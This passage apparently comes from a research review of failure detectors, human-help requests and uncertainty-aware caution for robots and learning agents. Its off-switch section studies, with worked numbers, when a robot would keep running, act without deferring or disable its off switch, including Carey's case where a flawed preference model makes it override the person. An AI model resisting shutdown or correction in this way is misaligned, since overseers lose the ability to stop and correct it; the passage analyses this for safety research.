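Xu and colleagues' detector, FAIL-Detect, treats failure detection as novelty detection. They train its score only on successful demonstrations, and anything sufficiently unlike them triggers the alarm. They tested nine scores, including logpZO, RND and two evidential methods, on four simulated tasks and the two real ones. They left out ensembles because ensembles take a lot of computation and because RND had done better in earlier work.

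Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that set off the alarm and the share of successful runs that do not. Guessing gives 50%. The best scores averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages somewhat overstate what an engineer could expect, because an engineer has to choose a score before knowing which will do best. logpZO and RND were the most dependable, ranking among the top three in 11 and 10 of 16 comparisons in simulation, respectively.

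STAC, a rival method, checks whether the policy's successive plans agree rather than measuring novelty. It was the most accurate in 4 of the 16 comparisons, but it had to sample 256 plans per step. That took 1.45 seconds, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO. STAC also usually raised its alarms after a successful run would have finished.

Alarms from logpZO came earlier, but some came at the moment of failure. Its score jumped when the gripper lost hold of a nut, and in another task when a hammer slipped as one arm passed it to the other. A nut lying on the table is unlike anything in a successful demonstration, so novelty can be a result of failure as well as a cause, and part of the 76% may reflect this. A late alarm still saves time when an arm drops a nut, but it does not help a delivery robot that is already falling down the stairs.

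### Novelty and undecided actions

Römer and colleagues designed their detector, FIPER, to distinguish failures from harmless novelty. It raises an alarm only when two scores are both high. Each score is summed over a short window, so one odd image is not enough to trigger an alarm.

The first score is RND, applied to the features that the policy's network extracts from the images. The second measures the policy's uncertainty. At each step, FIPER samples many plans and calculates their entropy, which is low when the plans fall into a few tight groups and high when they are scattered. Römer and colleagues chose entropy over variance because a robot may have two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, and plans split between them have a high variance even though either would work.

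The evaluation of FIPER covered three simulated and two real tasks, with changes such as different block sizes or a rotated rope. The table gives balanced accuracy for each score alone and for both together.

| Task | Novelty alone | Undecided actions alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 70% | 73% | 73% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 55% | 71% | 71% |
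| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 72% | 82% | 85% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| Average | 67% | 74% | 78% |

Four earlier detectors averaged between 61% and 69%, with logpZO the best. In all three simulated tasks, combining novelty with the policy's indecision predicted failure almost no better than indecision alone. With the T-shaped object, the novelty alarm typically went off in the first 2% of the run and barely distinguished failures from successes. But novelty helped a great deal with the chair. The averages are probably slightly too high for every method, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and type of threshold by its results on these same tasks.

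When FIPER required both signals to raise an alarm, it caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. When either signal was enough, with the same type of threshold, it caught every failure but raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs.

Even if FIPER leaves 65% of successful runs unflagged, it will raise many false alarms when failures are rare. If 100 of 1,000 runs fail, it would flag 91 of them and 315 of the successful runs, so only 22% of its alarms would be correct. If half of the runs fail, 72% of its alarms would be correct. The type of threshold that gave these results also lacks the conformal guarantee. The best threshold with that guarantee flagged 72% of failures and left 84% of successful runs unflagged.

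### The case against novelty alarms

Zhang and colleagues argue that human intervention should depend on whether the policy is failing, "rather than whether the current observation looks unfamiliar". A capable policy may cope with an unfamiliar scene, in which case calling a person is unnecessary and disruptive. Policies also often fail in ordinary scenes because an object slips, something blocks the camera's view or small control errors accumulate.

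Their own alarm examines how the policy arrives at its plan. An EqC policy starts from random noise and improves it in ten steps by climbing a learned function, called the energy, that is higher for better plans. The training procedure fixes how much energy a plan should still have to gain at each stage. The alarm score is the average size of the gap between the actual and the expected gain:

U = (1/K) Σ |rₖ|

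where K is the number of steps and rₖ is the gap at step k, divided by the squared distance between the initial noise and the final plan. A high score means that the search for a plan did not progress as it does for plans like those in the demonstrations.

Zhang and colleagues compared this score with Diff-DAgger, a detector that adds noise to the policy's finished plan and measures how badly the policy's network then predicts how to get back to the original plan. They used about 12,000 simulated runs from the original tasks and the seven altered versions, and reserved a tenth of them for setting thresholds. The first column below gives the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%.

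| Policy and alarm | Failed run scores higher | Failures caught | False alarms among successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ with Diff-DAgger | 84.3% | 61.3% | 10.2% |
| EqC policy with Diff-DAgger's method | 88.9% | 72.8% | 8.8% |
| EqC policy with its own alarm | 92.4% | 77.9% | 8.5% |

The middle row shows that more than half of the improvement in the first column came with the change of policy and the corresponding change in the error that Diff-DAgger measures. The new alarm accounts for the remaining gain of about 3.5 points. In 25 successful and 25 failed runs of a real block-stacking task in ordinary arrangements, the EqC score separated successes from failures early, while Diff-DAgger's scores for the two groups overlapped for most of the run.

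This comparison did not include ensembles, RND or density estimates. Its closest detector to a novelty measure was Diff-DAgger, whose error should be large for combinations of scene and plan unlike those in training. The case against those three methods therefore relies on reasoning, supported by the failure rates on LIBERO-Plus and the false alarms Xu and colleagues saw on their real robot.

The argument is strongest against alarms based on the scene as a whole. A robot that drops a block in an ordinary scene has entered an unfamiliar state, even though the table, camera and lighting have not changed. Römer and colleagues found that the average RND score was higher in failed runs under ordinary conditions than in successful runs under changed ones. A detector that checks every step can therefore catch some of the failures that Zhang and colleagues describe, though it may do so only after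 the slip. It cannot predict a failure caused by chance in a state the robot knows well.

### What uncertainty adds to predicted risk

Another option is to measure novelty and risk separately. In *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues built a robot that asked a person for help when a state was novel or risky. A state was novel if the robot had no example of what to do there, and risky if it estimated a low chance of completing the task. The first condition closely resembles García and Fernández's "no information on how to act", but here it is a separate reason to ask for help and does not define risk.

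Shithil and Liu applied the same division to reinforcement learning. Their arm, controlled by SEVI, starts from 50 successful demonstrations and improves its policy by trial and error. Before each action, an evidential network estimates the discounted probability of a future safety violation (close to what Geibel and Wysotzki call risk) and the epistemic uncertainty of that estimate. If either exceeds its threshold, a recovery policy acts instead. The recovery policy learned beforehand from 150 or 200 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm out of near-failures.

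There were three tasks. In simulation, the arm pulled the middle block out of a stack of three or carried a nut to a peg. On a real robot, it inserted a USB connector into a computer's circuit board. Unsafe events included dropped objects, excessive force and contact with forbidden areas. Each simulated result comes from five training runs, and each real one from three sessions of three hours. The table adds up the average number of unsafe events during training in the three tasks. (Shithil and Liu give the second figure only as a percentage difference, so it is approximate.)

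| When the recovery policy takes over | Unsafe events |
|---|---|
| Never | 776 |
| When uncertainty is high | about 695 |
| When predicted risk is high | 626 |
| When either is high | 479 |

Compared with the full system, removing the uncertainty signal increased unsafe events by 31%, and removing the risk signal increased them by about 45%. Uncertainty alone was less effective than risk alone, preventing only about a tenth of the unsafe events that occurred without a recovery policy. Still, using uncertainty alongside predicted risk helped a good deal. The benefit was largest on the real robot, where unsafe events fell from 32 per session to 15, and smallest for the nut, where they fell from 360 to 310.

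A likely reason is that the risk estimate is unreliable in unfamiliar states. Shithil and Liu tested this with moved cameras, shifted objects, new distractors and rearranged cables. Without the uncertainty signal, the balanced accuracy of their predictions fell from 83% to 66% for the blocks, from 52% to 46% for the nut and from 66% to 59% for the connector. When predictions are hardly better than guesses, a low predicted risk is weak evidence of safety. With the uncertainty signal, accuracy was higher throughout but still fell, to 80% for the blocks, 65% for the nut and 74% for the connector. In the changed connector task, even the full system missed 43% of the failures.

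As with PR-SRL, some of the benefit may come from handing over control more often, since at the same thresholds a rule with two triggers hands over in every situation where the rule with one trigger does, and in others too. But constant interruptions would probably have kept the arm from finishing its task, and the final success rate with the connector rose from 66% to 83%.

FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its signals fire, while SEVI needs just one of its two, although both methods did better with two signals than with either alone. Suppose two independent signals each catch 80% of failures and go off in 20% of successful runs. Requiring both would catch 64% of failures and give false alarms in 4% of successful runs. Accepting either would catch 96% of failures but give false alarms in 36% of successful runs. Requiring both suits a system that stops the robot or calls a person at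 each alarm, while accepting either suits one with a reliable recovery policy that hands control back within seconds.

FIPER and SEVI also use different kinds of signals. FIPER never learns from failures, so it has no estimate of risk, and it uses its second signal to filter out harmless novelty. SEVI estimates risk from recorded failures, so it can flag a dangerous state even when that state is familiar. A rule requiring both unfamiliarity and estimated risk would miss such a state.

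### From robot arms to reinforcement learning agents

Of these systems, only SEVI ran its alarm while the agent was learning by reinforcement. The others monitored fixed policies trained on demonstrations. Several things change when the agent learns by trial and error.

A conformal threshold is calibrated on successful runs of one policy. A learning agent keeps changing its policy, and therefore which states it visits, which removes the basis for the threshold's guarantee. Shithil and Liu fixed their thresholds before training and still got good results, but they claim no formal guarantee. Their agent also started from demonstrations of the task. An agent that started from random behaviour would spend much longer in states unlike any in the calibration data.

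An exploring agent also needs to enter new states, so false alarms can keep it from exploring as well as waste its time. In SEVI, they seem to have done little harm, since the full system reached the highest final success rate in all three tasks. However, it had a recovery policy trained specifically for the near-failures it was likely to meet.

FIPER's second signal, how scattered the policy's actions are, may not carry over to reinforcement learning at all. When a policy imitates competent people, its actions should scatter mainly where the demonstrations give it little guidance. But many reinforcement learning methods, including the one behind SEVI's task policy, deliberately keep actions somewhat random so that the agent keeps exploring. Scattered actions are then a weaker sign that the agent is in trouble. Römer and colleagues list reinforcement learning as future work.

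The largest difference is that demonstrations for imitation contain almost only successes, while a reinforcement learning agent's data also includes its failures. Distance from the demonstrations is therefore also distance from success, but a reinforcement learning agent can be familiar with situations in which it fails. Shithil and Liu's test of their uncertainty measure illustrates this, although they designed the test for another purpose. They chose a narrow gap between two ports on the circuit board where the arm tends to get stuck, and trained the network on 20, 100 or 200 failed runs from that spot. They then measured uncertainty on 50 further failures there. Uncertainty was lower when the network had trained on more failures.

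Epistemic uncertainty should behave this way, since the network had more data about the gap. But the arm got stuck in all of those runs, so the gap became more familiar without becoming safer. An alarm based on novelty alone would have been less likely to go off there after 200 failures than after 20.

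## What changes when the agent recognises that it does not know

Detecting an unfamiliar state makes an agent safer only if the agent then acts differently. The delivery robot is no safer if it registers the glass wall as strange but drives into it anyway. The fairest way to test whether unrecognised ignorance causes the danger is to compare agents that know equally little, only some of which change their behaviour when a state is unfamiliar.

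### The same networks with and without caution

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, made this comparison with pictures. Their agent saw handwritten digits and had eleven actions. Ten named a digit and earned 1 point if correct and nothing otherwise. The eleventh, asking for help, always earned 0.25 points. After training, the agent saw pictures of clothing, for which no digit is correct.

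Asking for help is the sensible response to a picture of a boot, since it was the only action that had always earned a reward. But an agent that predicted rewards with a single network and chose the action with the highest prediction asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing pictures. It chose a digit whenever any of its ten unreliable digit predictions exceeded 0.25. The same selection effect makes untried actions look good to a Q-learning agent. The drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues observed was evidently incomplete here. If every prediction had drifted to its training average, the predicted reward for each digit would have been about 0.1, and the agent would always have asked for help.

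The cautious method starts with 2,000 networks trained on the same digits from different random starting weights. In each of 100 rounds, it draws N networks, finds the k under which the current policy does worst, and adjusts the policy to do better under those. The agent plans for something close to the worst case when k = 1 and N = 20, and for the average when k = N.

Suppose three networks predict that answering "7" to a picture of a boot is worth 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and all three predict 0.25 for asking for help. An agent that averages the predictions will answer "7", because 0.4 is higher than 0.25. If the agent instead plans for the worst, it will compare 0.25 with the lowest prediction for "7", which is 0.1, and ask for help. The three predictions for asking for help are the same because its reward never varied in training, so nobody had to mark that action as safe.

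When the method worked out a policy for one picture at a time, the most cautious agent asked for help on 89% of the clothing pictures and 68% of the letters. That was 46 and 69 times as often, respectively, as the agent without caution. The letters it didn't ask about, such as o, s and z, looked like digits. It asked for help on only 2% of ordinary digits.

The result was much weaker when a single policy had to cover all the pictures at once. The most cautious agent then asked for help on 29% of the clothing and 6% of the letters. With a single policy, the method selects the networks that are worst on average across the whole set, and those may still be wrongly optimistic about a particular boot.

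Both kinds of agent used the same networks, so the difference came from how they used their uncertainty. But asking for help isn't the same as avoiding harm, and the clothing pictures had no true rewards. A small driving game came closer to measuring danger. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road, but in the test they also appeared on the road. The agent earned a point for each space it moved forward and lost points equal to twice its speed when it hit an obstacle. Agents without caution almost always drove at full speed. The more cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds, because some of their networks predicted that a collision on the road would be as bad as one in a ditch.

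The agents could also find cautious actions that depended on the situation. In one task, a signal showed whether help was available, and asking for help when it was unavailable brought a penalty. When faced with clothing, the cautious agents often asked for help if the signal was on and never if it was off.

The agent's caution depended on what it had already learned. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the digits (about 600 pictures), planning for the worst no longer made the agent ask for help. The networks had too little data to consistently predict a good reward for asking. An agent can therefore be very uncertain and still not know which action is safe. The method also requires exact knowledge of how actions change the state, which a robot in a new building may not have.

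### How rarely an agent can ask

A real mentor provides information, so an agent should need help less often as it learns. Plaut and colleagues studied how rarely an agent can ask for help without causing a catastrophe. Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one.

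Suppose a corridor has 1,000 short sections. In each section, one side is completely safe, but the safe side varies from section to section without any pattern. On the other side, the risk of harm rises from zero at the ends of the section to 1 in 2,000 in the middle. The robot passes 100,000 random points and asks the mentor, who always knows the safe side, 100 times. In at least 900 sections the robot never asks and can only guess. Each wrong guess is nearly harmless, but the robot's chance of getting through all 100,000 points safely is only about 1 in 75,000.

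This example satisfies local generalization, the assumption that an action borrowed from a nearby state is nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice. It is still difficult because the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the next. If the mentor's rule were "keep left before the lift and right after it", the agent could roughly locate where the rule changes by asking a few questions.

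The positive result therefore assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations to which the rules in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. It is 1 for the rule with a single switch at an unknown point and 1,000 for the corridor in which every section is independent. The class must have a finite VC dimension, and the states must not be too concentrated on a few points. The second condition is unnecessary if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure of simplicity.

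The algorithm combines ordinary learning with a test of familiarity:

1. The agent gives a weight to each rule the mentor might be following and uses the weighted rules to propose an action.
2. It finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor took that same action. If this state is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, copies the answer and stores it.
3. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.
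4. At random times, it also asks the mentor in familiar states, and it lowers the weight of every rule that would have given a different answer.

The proof limits the number of mistakes and the harm from each mistake separately. Learning from the random questions limits how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's. The familiarity test ensures that if the agent takes a wrong action, the mentor took that same action in a state within distance ε of the current one. Under the local generalization assumption, with constant L, the wrong action then raises the chance of catastrophe by at most Lε. The total added danger is therefore at most the expected number of mistakes multiplied by Lε.

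With the settings in a follow-up by Plaut and colleagues, an agent that runs for a million steps, in states described by one number, makes roughly 32 mistakes. Each adds about 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe, or 0.03 in total. The agent asks for help in about 3% of the steps. These figures leave out constants and logarithms. In a longer run, the agent makes more mistakes, but the stricter threshold makes the harm from each one shrink faster than the number of mistakes grows, so the total danger falls towards zero.

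The follow-up extends the guarantee to earning reward when errors are irreversible, as in "Heaven or Hell". An agent can earn less than its mentor by choosing worse actions in the states it reaches or by reaching worse states. The algorithm never uses observed rewards or payoffs, so the safety guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues use this to show that the agent is almost as likely as the mentor to stay out of any given set of bad states, so its average reward per step approaches the mentor's.

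If n numbers describe the state and the run lasts T steps, the upper bounds on the average loss per step and the rate of asking both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms. They shrink slowly when n is large.

| Numbers that describe the state | Rate of asking over a million steps | Length of run needed for a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 steps |
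| 2 | 10% | 10^12 steps |
| 5 | 32% | 10^24 steps |
| 12, as for the simulated helicopter | 59% | 10^52 steps |

The agent needs more answers from the mentor as the number of dimensions grows, because those answers have to cover the space of states. If each dimension is ten thresholds wide, covering the space takes about 10 answers in one dimension, 100 in two and a trillion in the helicopter's twelve. These are worst-case limits, and a helicopter that hovers near one spot visits only a tiny part of the space. Data from earlier flights would also reduce the need to ask the mentor. Still, Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

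The guarantee also relies on perfect measurements of distance, which amount to a perfect detector of unfamiliar states, but the detectors tested on robot arms missed many failures and raised many false alarms. The guarantee is also only relative to the agent's mentor, so if the mentor drives down the stairs, the agent may too.

### Uncertainty about the goal

In this algorithm, a fixed rule makes the agent ask. An agent that chooses actions by comparing their values may instead assign a higher value to not asking, or even to stopping people from switching it off. For example, a robot with a fixed task has a reason to keep running, because it can't finish the task once it is off.

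*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot would leave its off switch enabled. The robot aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The person knows which value is correct and blocks the action only if it is −20.

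- Acting immediately is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to the person is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The robot therefore does best by deferring. This gains it 2 more on average than acting, because the person prevents a loss of 20 that has a 10% chance of occurring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot considers both good and bad outcomes possible.

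The robot gains from deferring because the person's decision contains information. If the person pressed the switch at random 10% of the time, deferring would be worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, and the robot would do better to act. An uncertain robot will therefore defer only if it also expects the person to know something it doesn't.

People also make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with the same probability in the good and bad cases. The last column of the table gives the error rate at which deferring stops being better than acting.

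| Robot's probability of the bad case | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A robot that is certain about what a person wants has no reason to defer to them if they might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the person first communicates a preference and the robot learns from it. If the person is not fully rational, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch. Sometimes a robot would be right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

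Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the incentive to defer is fragile, because programmers' errors in the robot's model of human preferences can remove it. Suppose an action is worth 10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad. The probability that it is bad is 10%, but a flaw in the model makes the robot estimate 0.1%. The person deciding whether to switch the robot off errs in 1% of cases. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.97 and deferring 9.89, so it acts. In reality, acting is worth 7 and deferring 8.89. If the person pressed the switch, there would be a 91% chance, according to the robot's model, that this was a mistake.

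This is again unrecognised ignorance, but about the goal instead of the surroundings. The off-switch result shows why a robot with well-founded doubts would accept correction, but it doesn't ensure that a robot has those doubts when it needs them.

One reply is to build doubt into the robot. If it never put the probability of the bad case below 1%, it would defer to this person, because it could then tolerate an error rate of up to 2%. This minimum probability has to be higher for people who err more often, and the robot would keep asking even when its confidence was justified. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves open whether designers can find starting beliefs that inherently favour deferring.

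Designers could also use a fixed rule, instead of the robot's value estimates, to decide when to hand over control. In PI-SRL, the baseline policy takes over in unknown states, whatever reward the agent expects there. Errors in the value estimates can't prevent this handover, but it can still fail if the agent mistakes an unknown state for a familiar one.

### What caution costs

The off-switch game has no penalty for asking. If each interruption carried a penalty of 0.5 points, asking would be worthwhile when the bad case has a probability of 10%, since it gains 2 points before the penalty, but not at 1%, where it gains only 0.2. An agent that asks about everything may also tire the person, who would then make more errors, and deferring to them would be less valuable.

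Help can also arrive too late. Both the off-switch game and the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues assume that the person answers before anything else happens. Suppose the delivery robot stops in a busy doorway because it doesn't recognise the floor beyond. Driving on has a 10% chance of causing an accident. Waiting in the doorway has a 0.5% chance each second that somebody will trip over the robot. After 21 seconds, waiting is as dangerous as driving on. If the operator's answer is wrong and harmful 4% of the time, that point comes after only about 13 seconds.

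The robot can recognise that it doesn't know what to do without knowing which of these risks is greater. It may need to move to a safer place before it asks for help, and to do that it must know where it can safely wait. The agents that had seen only 600 digits lacked this kind of knowledge, since they had not learned that asking for help reliably led to good results.

Caution can also reduce reward without reducing harm. Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, tested a planner that avoids states in which its predictions are uncertain. It uses an ensemble to predict where each sequence of actions would lead, then gives the sequence the score

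R = (sum of predicted rewards) − βω

where ω measures how much the predicted states vary and β sets the strength of the penalty.

They tested the planner on a cart that has to balance a pole. Before training the ensemble, they removed all data in which the pole tilted more than 6 degrees to one side. With the penalty, the agent spent less time in that range, but it also earned less reward. The results varied less between the three training runs, which helps if an operator needs predictable behaviour.

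Radic Webster and Flach describe this as a trade-off between risk and return because they define unsafe regions as those where the agent lacks knowledge, which is the stronger version of the claim about unfamiliarity. But a tilt of 7 degrees to the left is no more dangerous than one to the right, because balancing a pole is a symmetrical task. The left side was unfamiliar only because the experimenters had deleted the data for it. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can avoid what it doesn't know and lose reward by doing so, but not that it avoids any harm.

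### Gathering information instead of holding back

An agent that avoids unfamiliar states learns little about them. Banerjee and Goan (2026) argue in *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* that sometimes neither caution nor waiting will resolve the agent's uncertainty, so it must act to find out what is wrong.

The main example is a robot with a loose wheel that it has not detected. When the robot ends up somewhere unexpected, it may have misjudged its position, or its wheels may no longer move it as they used to. The robot is in an "epistemic trap" because it needs to know its position to work out how its wheels respond, and vice versa. The proposed solution is for the robot to interrupt its journey and make small test movements that identify the fault.

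The evidence of the problem comes from a simulated two-legged walker. Banerjee and Goan trained an agent in normal conditions, then hid some of its sensor readings, changed its physics or did both. The physics changes included a heavier body and delayed actions. In one severe case, hiding sensors reduced performance by 19% and changing the physics reduced it by 27%. Doing both reduced it by 77%, well above the 46% expected from adding the separate losses.

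In only about 13% of the 120 combinations of settings, the two problems together caused a loss that exceeded the sum of their separate losses by more than 5% of normal performance. The figure was about 23% when actions were delayed and 9% when they weren't. The two problems can therefore make each other worse, but in most combinations they did not do so meaningfully.

To detect the trap, Banerjee and Goan propose measuring κ, the mutual information between the agent's position and its physics. This is how much the agent would learn about one by learning about the other. Suppose the robot considers two explanations equally likely: it is in the corridor and its wheels are sound, or it is in the lobby and one wheel is loose. Finding out whether a wheel is loose would also settle where the robot is, so κ is 1 bit. If all four combinations of place and wheel condition were equally likely, finding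 out about the wheel would reveal nothing about position, and κ would be 0.

Mutual information is hard to compute for a real robot, so the experiments use a substitute that adds the uncertainty about position to the uncertainty about physics. In the example, this sum is 2 bits both for a robot in the trap and for one with two unrelated problems, so it can't distinguish them. The formula also takes the share of hidden sensors and the length of the delay as inputs, and adds an extra amount when sensors are hidden and there is a delay. The combined condition therefore scores high partly because of how the formula is written. A robot with an undetected fault wouldn't have these two inputs.

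When κ is high, the proposed agent would give more weight to actions that reveal how its body and surroundings now work, and it would accept less risk. Banerjee and Goan report no experiment in which an agent does this, although they cite earlier work on agents that actively explore within a set of states judged to be safe. In their own experiment, the walker's policy did not respond to κ. They also acknowledge that the ensemble was frozen, so it couldn't have learned from test movements even if the agent had made them, and they suggest adding a second ensemble that keeps learning.

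Testing improves safety only when the alternatives are riskier. In the earlier example of the lorry whose signals the robot can't interpret, driving on and stopping each carried an average accident risk of 30%. If the robot could edge forward to see which way the lorry was moving, at a 1% risk, its total risk would fall to about 1.1%. At the gap that might contain glass, stopping had a risk of only 0.1%, so the same test would increase the danger, though it could still be worth doing to save time.

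Test movements have their own risks, and the robot has to judge those risks before it knows what is wrong. A robot with a loose wheel can turn the wheel back and forth in the middle of an empty room and lose only time, but at the top of a staircase the same movement could make the robot fall down the stairs.
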